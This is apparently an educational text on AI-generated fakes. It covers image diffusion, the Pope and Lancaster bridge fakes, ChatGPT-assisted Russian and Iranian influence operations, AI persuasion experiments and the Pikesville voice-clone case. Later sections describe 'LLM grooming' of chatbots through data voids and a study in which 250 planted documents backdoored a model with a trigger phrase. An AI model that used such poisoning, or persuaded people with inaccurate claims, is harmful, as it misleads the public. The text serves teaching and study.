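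To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise as if there were a photograph underneath. The program removes a small part of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and passes the result back to the network. Ho and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each picture. Removing all the noise at once would not work with this method, because countless pictures could lie behind the same noise. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, the best single prediction at that stage is an average of them all, which is a blur. Small steps let the picture form gradually, large shapes first and fine details last. Newer methods need far fewer steps, sometimes only one.

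The prompt steers this process. During training the network also receives a description of each picture, but the program sometimes leaves it blank, so the network learns to estimate noise with and without a description. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed how to combine the two estimates when making a picture. Their experiments used simple categories such as a breed of dog. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula for written captions:

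steered estimate = estimate without prompt + *s* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Suppose the estimate for one pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. If *s* is 1, the steered estimate is 0.5, the same as with the prompt. If *s* is 3, the steered estimate is 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, so the program exaggerates the prompt's effect. A higher *s* generally gives pictures that fit the prompt more closely but vary less.

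No step in this process checks whether the scene happened. Training measures only how far the estimated noise is from the real noise. A model that has learned from photographs of Francis and photographs of puffer jackets can combine the two, whatever he actually wore. A company can refuse certain prompts, and Higgins said that Midjourney banned him after the Trump pictures, Fortune (2023) reported. But such a rule only limits which pictures people can make. A picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket becomes misleading only when somebody presents it as a photograph or takes it for one.

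### Why the visible mistakes faded

The Pope picture contained mistakes that anyone could see by zooming in. His hand was smeared around an object that Hyperallergic could not identify and that DW later described as a coffee cup. The crucifix was crude and the lenses of his glasses were warped.

Hands were a known weakness of Midjourney, probably for two reasons. A hand fills a small part of most photographs, so a badly drawn one adds little to the average error that training tries to reduce. Hands also look different across photographs, since fingers curl, overlap or disappear behind objects. A network can learn that a finger usually has another finger beside it without learning that a hand has five. Lettering has a similar problem, because a slightly wrong stroke turns a letter into nonsense. A generator may draw leaves just as inaccurately, but few viewers know trees as well as they know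 hands and letters.

These limits are not permanent, since larger networks with more training and finer detail make fewer such errors. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, Midjourney released a version that drew hands better in the same month the Pope picture appeared. Midjourney reached version 8.2 in July 2026. Del Walker, a video game artist, told AFP in 2023 that updates could remove the telltale signs and that people could already edit them out. People also tend to post the best of several attempts, so the fakes in circulation have fewer flaws than a generator's typical output.

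Some fake videos can still be spotted because objects behave inconsistently from one moment to the next, a clue that a single image can't provide. In its *Fact Check* (2026) on a clip of an aeroplane spinning along a runway, Lead Stories pointed out that the plane appeared to run over workers who then emerged unharmed.

### The bridge at Lancaster

Fakes are especially persuasive when people already expect bad news. On 28 February 2025, seven weeks before Francis died, an X user posted condolences with a picture of his body lying in front of a congregation. Francis was seriously ill in hospital at the time. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) found that the picture was AI-made.

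A fake picture stopped trains in England later that year. On the night of Wednesday 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District. It did no reported damage, but a picture soon appeared on social media showing the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, with part of its wall collapsed and rubble on the ground. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway lines, learned of the picture in the early hours of Thursday, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025). It stopped trains for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge, which was intact. The stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, 1News (2025) reported.

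The evidence that AI made the picture is weaker than the headlines suggest. According to GDN Online, a BBC journalist put it through a chatbot, which pointed out places that somebody might have altered. Chatbots make too many mistakes for that to settle the matter. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, says that the picture's origin was still unverified two weeks later and that there was no formal investigation. PetaPixel calls the maker a prankster, but the motive is unknown. The picture may have been a deliberate hoax or a joke for friends that spread too far.

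Caulfield's test would not have helped Network Rail. A collapsed bridge would certainly make the news, but at that hour no reporter would have had time to look. Network Rail also could not safely wait for news reports. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance that the damage was real would have justified a 90-minute delay, because sending a train onto a broken bridge would have been far worse.

Lord Hendy, a government minister, told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from the public. His answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), says that staff slow or stop trains while they check such reports against CCTV, drivers' accounts and structural sensors. The comparison is fair, since a hoax caller could have caused the same delay in 1990. But whoever posted the bridge picture didn't have to lie directly to the railway,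 as a caller would have, and only needed to put it where worried people would pass it on.

In 2023 Poynter's writer thought that a large-scale AI fake that measurably disrupted real life was still some time away. The Lancaster picture caused a small but measurable disruption, delaying 32 trains. It was also more specific than the Pope picture, because it showed a particular bridge on the night when people were wondering about damage.

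### Does a joke need a label?

Much humour depends on a moment of belief, and a large "AI" label would have spoiled Alpuche's joke. Satirists also faked pictures long before image generators existed. But people reasonably treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, and those who saw the Pope on a phone had no other clue to whether the picture was real. A small mark in the corner might have satisfied both sides, because viewers could have laughed before noticing it.

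An AI label attached to a post disappears when somebody copies only the video. The runway clip carried an AI label on TikTok, but an X user later presented it as real. In October 2026 Lead Stories described the same thing happening to a video of a ship under an enormous wave. Copies labelled as AI had been online since at least March, and nobody knew who had made the original. Hidden watermarks are one attempt to solve the problem of lost labels.

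People disagree about who should be responsible. The maker knows the picture is fake and can mark it before anyone else sees it, but has no control over the copies. Xavier posted his pictures where people would understand them, which may have been all that anyone could ask of him. He later suggested that AI pictures of public figures might be where to draw the line, though he saw no harm in a fake Van Gogh. Fast Company Middle East's *The guy behind 'Balenciaga Pope' wants people to stop stealing* reports that two months after the Pope picture, he complained that somebody else was claiming his images of Elon Musk embracing robots as their own. A mark in the images could have protected him as well as his audience.

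Alpuche's conduct is harder to defend because he knew the picture was AI-made and posted it where others did not know. The people who shared it after him in good faith were at most careless. Alpuche himself suggested that apps should label their users' AI content. A platform, unlike an individual, can label every copy at once, but it has to know which pictures are AI-made. A mistaken AI label on a real photograph of a broken bridge could be dangerous.

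A class could divide 100 points of blame for the Pope picture among Xavier, Alpuche, the people who shared it, Twitter and Midjourney. Pupils could then divide the blame for the Lancaster picture twice, supposing first that its maker meant to stop the trains and then that the picture was a joke for friends. The delay is the same in both versions, so any change in a pupil's points shows how much weight that pupil gives to intention.

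## Influence campaigns that used ChatGPT

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes both as covert influence operations, in which people try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are. The Russian group used a research centre as a front, and the Iranian group used invented journalists. Both groups set out to deceive, although much of what they published was not false.

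### A research centre with an invented leader

The Social Research Center presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026, in the news site The Record) reports that Russian operators appeared to control the centre through a made-up identity. They recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These employees did their research in good faith and wrote much of what the centre published. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the centre's supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist.

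The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but it also touched on politics in Argentina and Bolivia. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Some reports discussed pay, hiring and firing, so OpenAI concluded that the operators ran the centre. They also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

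Some fakes reached the public. In Ecuador, the campaign spread a clip in which the Ukrainian consul seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In Bolivia, during anti-government protests in May 2026, it released a clip in which a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim. OpenAI linked ChatGPT to scripts, so the voices may have come from another program or from actors.

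In one episode, the operators reported that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

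According to OpenAI, the operators sometimes took credit for results they hadn't caused, so their claim to have caused the school event deserves some doubt. If they did send the message, a school could have found out it was fake by calling the education authority on a number that didn't come from the message. A class could discuss how many schools would make that call when an instruction looks official.

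### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian accounts used seven fake journalists to pitch editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to write the pitches and polish long articles. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. That is about one article a month for each name, and an ordinary freelance writer could produce more, so ChatGPT probably helped mainly by improving the English rather than increasing the number of articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

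The outlets were mostly small or medium-sized, though one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. Another fake author posted in the community section of the American news site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without prior review. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

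An article with accurate facts and a false byline is hard to classify. Readers of an opinion piece about a war use the author's identity to judge the author's motives, and the fake name prevented them from doing so. Pupils could decide whether an accurate article about the war misleads more when a government agent writes it under a concealed identity than when the agent signs it openly.

### How much attention the campaigns drew

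OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he investigated such campaigns for OpenAI. A campaign scores low if its posts stay among its own accounts, 4 if mainstream media pick it up, 5 if a celebrity or politician amplifies it, and 6 if it triggers a policy response or a call for violence. The Russian campaign scored 5, the highest rating OpenAI had yet given. The Iranian articles scored 4.

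The Iranian operators also posted batches of comments on social media in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the comments only 2. The operators used ChatGPT on similar topics for both the articles and the comments, but only the articles appeared in outlets that already had readers.

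Other campaigns fit this pattern. None of the first five that OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), Nimmo said that AI helped with volume and translation but not with distribution. Across the 30 operations OpenAI had exposed by October 2026, those that placed material in real media generally went further than those that relied on fake accounts.

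A rating of 5 doesn't show that many people saw or believed a story, because the scale records only which kinds of people and outlets the story reached. One politician's reaction can therefore raise the score a lot. Johnson treats official denials as a sign that a story has grown too big to ignore, but a government may deny a rumour about the water supply within hours, even if few people have heard it, because panic would be harmful.

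Almost all of this evidence also comes from OpenAI, whose product the operators used. OpenAI can see activity on its own accounts but not what a campaign does with a freely downloadable model, and it may catch careless operators more often than careful ones. It also has a commercial interest in concluding that AI only made old methods easier. The published details do support that conclusion, since the front organisation, the unwitting staff and the false bylines would all have worked without a chatbot.

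### Whether generators make much difference

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argued that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown. They wrote that people can already find more falsehoods online than they could ever read, and that most people read very few. Those who read a lot of misinformation seek it out, often because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. Producing more of it therefore changes little unless more people want it or it reaches people who would otherwise not see it.

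In one campaign that OpenAI exposed, the operators tried to flood Facebook comment sections, but most of the comments OpenAI found received no replies, likes or shares, and none received more than single-digit numbers of them. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, also describes AI-enabled campaigns whose mass-produced posts got minimal engagement.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubted that better-looking misinformation would matter much. Reliable items are so much more common that a small improvement in them can outweigh a large one in misleading items. Suppose a person sees 100 reliable items for every misleading one. If AI makes the reliable items 1% more appealing, the person might read one more of them. The misleading items would have to become twice as appealing to match that gain. With 20 reliable items for each misleading one, they would have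 to become 20% more appealing.

The sum treats all items as equal, but a false report that the water is about to be cut off could do more harm than a hundred dull true reports do good. The Iranian case also weakens the argument by Simon, Altay and Mercier that most people are safe because they rely on a few mainstream outlets. Better writing helped the invented journalists get past editors, who decide what readers see. The outlets were minor, however, so the case does not overturn the argument.

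In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect influence campaigns to use malicious swarms, which they define as sets of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human help. Thousands of such accounts could join different communities, use each one's slang and appear to agree with one another independently. People often take agreement among independent strangers as evidence, so a swarm could mislead them by faking that agreement.

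Before the 2016 American election, a Russian agency ran fake Twitter accounts, but 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI removes. A sceptic would answer that the users who saw most of the material were mainly committed Republicans, so faster operators would have reached the same willing audience.

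An experiment on Reddit lends the warning some support. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted about 1,700 AI-written comments in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a survivor of sexual assault. According to the researchers' draft, the comments changed people's minds at three to six times the rate of human comments. When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish. Unlike the usual audience for propaganda, people in the forum had asked for counterarguments, which gave the comments an advantage. The case also suits a classroom debate, because the researchers used deception to study the risk of AI deception.

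Nobody has yet documented a full AI swarm changing public opinion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes swarms as emerging but not yet entrenched. It suggests that a shortage of training text in some languages may limit fully automated campaigns there.

The largest test so far came in 2024, when nearly half the world's population could vote in elections. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed those elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that the predicted effects of generative AI did not appear, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered more. They note that votes are hard to change by any method. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements in the 2024 American presidential election, but a review of 40 earlier field experiments estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising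 on general-election votes was zero.

In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner. The campaign relied more on influencers and networks of accounts than on AI generators, and nobody has shown how many votes it changed. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote, so the fake did not decide the result, though it may have misled some of her supporters.

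Simon, Altay and Mercier warn that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with strong news media. The Russian campaign targeted Latin America, so findings from U.S. elections may not apply there.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

"The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI", published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest experiments on whether chatbots can change political views. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a statement about it from 0 to 100. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade.

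A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views about 40% more than a 200-word message by the same model. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

In the experiments, tailoring arguments to facts about the participant added less than a point to the persuasive effect on average, which supports sceptics of personal targeting. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. A conversation that would otherwise move somebody 8 points would then move them about 12 points with the training or 10 with the instructions. A small, freely downloadable model with the extra training did about as well as GPT-4o, so a propagandist would not need a leading company's best system.

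The most effective instruction for persuading people was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of about 467,000 claims, they found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to use plenty of information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-up, which moved people's views by about 16 points, roughly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

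False claims do not seem to have persuaded people better than true ones, since telling a model to use false information did not make it more persuasive. More likely, people respond to a large number of specific claims, and a model that has to supply many runs out of facts it knows and starts guessing. Simon and Altay had suggested months earlier that models persuade because they offer factual information, but left open how much persuasiveness depends on accuracy. According to the *Science* results, models do persuade with information, but listeners can't count on it being true.

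A related study in *Nature*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved voters who had backed the other side by around 10 points.

These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but the researchers recruited people to take part in the conversations. A campaign has to find people willing to spend several minutes arguing with its chatbot. In one study that Simon and Altay cite, AI was as persuasive as humans per person reached, but the cost of reaching people made it harder to use on a large scale than ordinary campaigning. This is less of an obstacle for chatbots that people already choose to consult. The companies that train those chatbots have the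 most direct control over what they argue, but propagandists without that control can try to influence the text the chatbots draw on.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites, unconnected with the old Soviet newspaper, that republish stories from Russian state media and similar sources. Schroeder and colleagues note that the network duplicates articles across hundreds of web addresses, is awkward to read and gets few human visitors. They infer that it targets the programs that gather web text for language models, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

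If developers include such pages in a chatbot's training text, the model may learn the falsehoods. A chatbot that searches the web may also find one of the pages and repeat its claims the same day, regardless of its training.

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. Of the 450 responses, 33% repeated the falsehood and about 12% linked directly to a Pravda site. A few months later Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots with their own questions and found that 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, sometimes to debunk it. These references appeared mostly when a question concerned an obscure claim that few reliable sources had covered, a gap that researchers call a data void.

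The choice of questions accounts for much of the gap. NewsGuard started from falsehoods it knew the network was pushing and, as in its other audits, included questions that were not neutral. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the network because good information is missing (a "data void"), and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation. But someone who deliberately fills a data void is also manipulating chatbots, even if the method works only on obscure subjects. Blocking the network's sites would help against grooming, but fixing a data void also requires someone to publish accurate pages.

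There is less evidence about planting misinformation in a model's training data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The number needed did not grow with the size of the model or its training data, so adding clean text does not protect against that kind of attack. However, no other documents in the training data contradicted what the planted ones taught about the trigger phrase. Changing what a model states about a well-known war is presumably much harder, because thousands of documents would contradict the planted ones.

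### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people deny real events, because once the public knows that recordings can be fake, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine one. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fake. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had filmed them.

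Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they showed participants reports of real political scandals, some as text and some with video. Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one kind of response, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed opponents and called on supporters to rally round.

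Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician when people had read about the scandal, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They had little or no effect when people had seen video. The false denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could produce a realistic video from a written request. Real video may now be easier to dismiss as fake, and a teacher who trains pupils to doubt every clip could make such denials more believable. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that this tactic does not depend on AI, since Trump had already questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, a 2005 recording of him boasting about groping women. They think a denial succeeds mainly when people already trust the person making it.

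In "Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop" (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini argues that the harm from deepfakes goes beyond individual scandals, because recordings support the whole practice of relying on what other people say. If two pupils give a teacher different accounts of a fight in a corridor, security camera footage can show which of them is right. Even if nobody watches the footage, pupils who know the camera is there have a reason to tell the truth. If anyone could plausibly call the footage fake, it would settle fewer disputes, and pupils would have less reason to be honest even about events that no camera recorded.

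Joshua Habgood-Coote, another philosopher, objects that this overstates the technology's power. People have faked photographs since the nineteenth century, and photographs became trustworthy evidence because photographers, editors and courts developed rules for handling them and punished people who broke those rules. He argues that better fakes call for better rules, and he sees no reason to expect knowledge to collapse.

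The school in the example could follow such rules because it knows where its camera is, who can access the footage and whether anyone has copied it. A parent who receives a clip from an unknown number has none of this information. Habgood-Coote's answer therefore works better for newspapers and courts than for the places where most pupils would come across a damaging recording.

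## The fake recording of a school principal

In January 2024 an audio clip spread among the pupils and parents of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, Maryland. It sounded like a secret recording of the principal, Eric Eiswert, making racist and antisemitic remarks, but the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made it with an AI voice-cloning service. Darien, who had a grudge, worked alone and needed little more than a subscription, whereas the Russian and Iranian campaigns needed teams of operators. Fortune (2024) reported that the authorities thought the fake recording was among the first cases of its kind in the United States.

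### The clip and how it spread

The speaker in the clip mocked Black pupils' test results, named staff members and said they should never have been hired, and threatened to "join the other side" if one more Jewish person complained.

In *‘Life will never be the same’*, Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) report the facts that a prosecutor read out in court. Darien had uploaded audio of a private conversation with Eiswert in Eiswert's office in 2023 to a voice-cloning website. Such systems have already learned how speech sounds from many speakers, so they need only a short sample to pick up one person's pitch, accent and pace. They can then produce a recording of that voice reading any script the user supplies. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news site, one minute of speech and a tool costing $5 a month could be enough. Somebody then edited the fake recording and added background noise to make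 it more realistic.

Police believed the motive was revenge. Eiswert had talked to Darien about not renewing his contract and had begun investigating a $1,916 payment that Darien approved for his own roommate. The payment was for coaching girls' soccer, which the roommate did not do.

Darien emailed the clip to two other teachers under the subject line "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording", and it appeared on social media about half an hour later. One of the teachers told police that she had forwarded it to a pupil who she knew would spread it quickly, as well as to the press and the civil rights organisation NAACP. An Instagram account about crime in Baltimore, with more than 250,000 followers, also posted it.

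The school system removed Eiswert from the school at once. Strangers threatened him, and police patrolled his home. So many angry people called the school that the office struggled to answer parents' routine calls. Teachers who believed the clip feared that the building had hidden microphones, and one person took sensitive phone calls in a parked car. The clip was fake, but their worry had some basis, since Darien did have audio of a private conversation in the principal's office.

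### How investigators exposed it

On the day the clip spread, Eiswert told detectives that he had never made the remarks, thought AI had produced them and suspected Darien. Billy Burke, the head of Eiswert's union, was the only official to suggest publicly that the clip was AI-made. Many current and former pupils believed the clip was real. They had little reason to trust Eiswert's denial, since a guilty principal would also have denied it.

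In March, specialists told The Banner that the voice was flat, the background unusually clean and the breathing irregular. Several detection programs also classified the clip as fake, but the specialists could not be certain. Two forensic experts helped the police. Catalin Grigoras, of the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated audio with background noise added later. Hany Farid, of the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that somebody had spliced several recordings together.

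Audio analysis could not show who had made the clip. The police connected Darien to the email account that had sent it, and found that he had used the school's network to search for AI tools. They arrested him on 25 April 2024, more than three months after the clip appeared. Unlocking his phone took nine months. Its contents showed that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning" and paid for an account on the website. Most of this evidence was unavailable to the pupils and parents who had to decide in January whether to believe the clip.

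### How the court cases ended

In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts that prosecutors could prove their case but does not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail for disturbing school operations, an offence with a maximum of six months. No charge dealt directly with his use of another man's voice. Maryland legislators considered a bill that year to ban the use of AI to impersonate people but did not pass it, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

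Investigators also found evidence on Darien's devices that he had sexually exploited teenage boys. He pleaded guilty to a federal charge, and a judge sent him to prison in November 2026 (Segelbaum, 2026, *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced*). His sentence was 20 years, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

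That prison sentence had nothing to do with the clip, but a reader could easily think otherwise. Colomine (2026), in *Exdirector de Pikesville condenado a 20 años tras escándalo de deepfake 2026*, correctly identifies Darien as the former *director deportivo*, or athletic director. The headline shortens this to *exdirector*, and in Spanish a school's *director* is normally its principal. Even without AI, the headline alone could lead readers to conclude that Eiswert, the victim, had gone to prison for 20 years over a deepfake.

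Eiswert now leads a middle school. He sued the school system, and the two sides settled in 2025 on undisclosed terms, The Banner reported.

### The people the clip wronged

Eiswert lost his post, his safety and much of his reputation. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) argues that a deepfake can wrong somebody even without such damage. She considers deepfakes "morally suspect" but not always wrong. Darien's clip fails all three of her tests, which are whether the person shown would object, whether the deepfake deceives anyone and what its maker intended.

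De Ruiter gives most weight to whether the person shown would object. This is partly based on Immanuel Kant's view that we must never treat people merely as a means to our own ends. Darien used Eiswert's voice as a tool against him. But forging a colleague's signature would also override that person's will, so Kant's principle does not explain what is special about deepfakes. For that, de Ruiter draws on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people are their bodies rather than simply having them. People recognize us by our faces and voices, so faking these interferes with how others come to know us. De Ruiter concludes that people have a moral right to "digital self-representation". This right forbids others to manipulate their image or voice in realistic recordings to which they would object, but it does not let them control everything that others show of them.

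On this view, a sexual deepfake wrongs the person in it even if nobody else ever sees it. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, also looks beyond harm, but bases the wrong on authority, since people have a legitimate interest in deciding how others may use their image. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, add illocutionary wronging, which means forcing people into statements they should never have had to make. Eiswert had to tell detectives, and in effect the whole county, that he did not despise his pupils.

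Darien also wronged the people who believed the clip. Black pupils and Jewish families thought that the head of their school held them in contempt, and this hurt them even though Eiswert had never said the words. Darien's plan also depended on their anger, so Kant's objection applies to his treatment of them as much as to his treatment of Eiswert.

The recording also harmed people it neither imitated nor deceived. The speaker addresses someone called "Kathy", and the public took this to be Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal. According to the Banner's report on the lawsuit she filed in June 2026, Albert says that people called her a racist and threatened her online, that she moved to another school and put up security cameras, and that she is now afraid of having her voice recorded. Much of this resembles what happened to Eiswert, but the right to digital self-representation would not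 protect her because the clip did not imitate her voice. The judge, who is Black, told Darien that he had harmed people who had actually experienced racism. Pupils who report racist teachers may now be taken less seriously.

### Dividing the responsibility

How much blame each party deserves depends on what it knew and what it could have done differently.

Darien knew the most. He had saved a file called "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3" and sent the clip out under an alarming subject line. He told the court that he had never intended to harm anyone, and his lawyer argued that AI was so new that he could not have foreseen the consequences. But people already knew that lying about a colleague could cause harm.

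The teacher who forwarded the email is harder to judge. Police did not charge her, and it is not publicly settled whether she believed the clip was real. If she did, sending it to the NAACP was a way of reporting misconduct by someone with power over children. Sending it to a pupil is much harder to defend, even if the clip had been real, because she used the pupil to spread it and left Eiswert no chance to answer.

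The Instagram account could have asked Eiswert for a reply or waited a day before posting the clip. Instagram itself had less information to act on. Specialists were still not certain two months later whether the recording was fake, and removing a genuine one would have protected a racist principal. Instagram's duty to label or remove the clip grew stronger as evidence emerged, and was strongest after the arrest.

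The voice-cloning company could have asked for proof that Eiswert agreed to the cloning. Some services require the speaker to read out a set sentence, which someone with only an old recording cannot supply. But people who can no longer speak because of illness would fail the same check, and recreating their voices, a use de Ruiter mentions, is one of the best uses of the technology. A company would need another way for them to prove who they are.

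The school system also had a responsibility to act quickly, since a principal who really held those views should not have been running the school. But Superintendent Myriam Rogers publicly condemned the remarks as "disturbing" while their authenticity was in doubt. According to K-12 Dive, Eiswert's lawsuit claimed that the union had told the district about forensic experts who found the clip fraudulent, and that the district did nothing to correct the record. Albert makes a similar complaint. The district could have removed Eiswert during the investigation and said plainly that it did not yet know whether the recording was genuine. A class could draft that message to parents and check that it would be fair to everyone whether the clip turned out to be real or fake.

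### What if the facts had been different?

Suppose pupils had cloned Eiswert's voice to announce that the canteen would serve only sprouts, and had labelled the clip as a joke. The clip would have fooled nobody, and the pupils would have meant no harm. De Ruiter accepts deepfakes that the person shown would not foreseeably disapprove of, so the pupils could go ahead if Eiswert was known to enjoy such jokes. Kirkpatrick's argument still gives them a reason to ask him first, because the decision is his even if he is sure to say yes. A label would not have made Darien's recording acceptable, because it would have removed the deception but left the same words in Eiswert's voice.

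Satire of powerful people is a harder case for de Ruiter. In a 2018 video, Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen shows the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the words. If the target's objection were always decisive, politicians could veto any realistic satire of themselves. The right de Ruiter defends covers only realistic recordings, so it doesn't restrict cartoonists or stage impressionists, but a defender of satire may also want an exception for public figures. Pupils could discuss whether a head teacher counts as a public figure.

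If Eiswert had agreed to a fake recording for an assembly about deepfakes, his consent would not have covered a pupil posting it without saying it was fake. Consent also does not always make a deepfake acceptable. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose team orders a deepfake of him insulting a minority. The team clearly labels it as fake so that he can disown it while still stirring up hatred. The minority is harmed even though he consents and nobody is fooled.

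A parent who believed the Pikesville clip and sent it to other parents was not lying. A parent who did so on the first day, when the superintendent was also treating the clip as real, deserves little blame. Sharing it after the union had questioned it was more careless. Once the truth came out, even a blameless sharer had a duty to tell everyone they had sent it to. That duty matters because falsehoods linger. Albert says the top search results for her name still refer to the recording.

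### Pupils as makers, sharers and targets

Adults made and first shared the Pikesville clip, but pupils also make and share deepfakes. In summer 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, surveyed 1,316 pupils and 1,006 teachers. Education Week (2024) reported that 40% of the pupils and 29% of the teachers knew of a deepfake of someone connected with their school in the past school year.

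Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*, asked pupils about their own conduct. They surveyed 205 pupils in Years 7 to 10, at three government schools in New South Wales, before a one-day AI workshop, and 163 afterwards. Before the workshop the pupils answered as follows:

| Experience with deepfakes | Share of pupils |
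|---|---|
| Had seen one | 82.4% |
| Had shared one | 18.5% |
| Had made one | 7.3% |
| Had been the subject of one | 6.8% |
| Knew how to report one | 50.7% |
| Felt sure what to do if they were the subject | 34.1% |

The 7.3% comes to about 15 pupils. The survey's definition of a deepfake covered a friend's face on a film star as well as a cruel forgery, so the figures show how common the practice is but not how often it is wrong. The figures may not hold for boys, because two of the schools were girls' schools. The last two rows show the largest practical gap. Half the pupils could report a deepfake, but only a third felt sure what to do if they appeared in one.

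The workshop began with how AI works and its ethics. Some groups then studied safety and misinformation, while others studied careers. Afterwards pupils rated their knowledge of AI much higher, with an effect size *r* of 0.445, or very roughly 1 standard deviation, the unit used for lesson effects. The pupils were rating themselves, from "none" to "expert", straight after a day of lessons on the subject, so this is weaker evidence of learning than the same gain on a skill test would be. They also reported a better understanding of how developers train AI (0.399) and of bias and errors (0.302).

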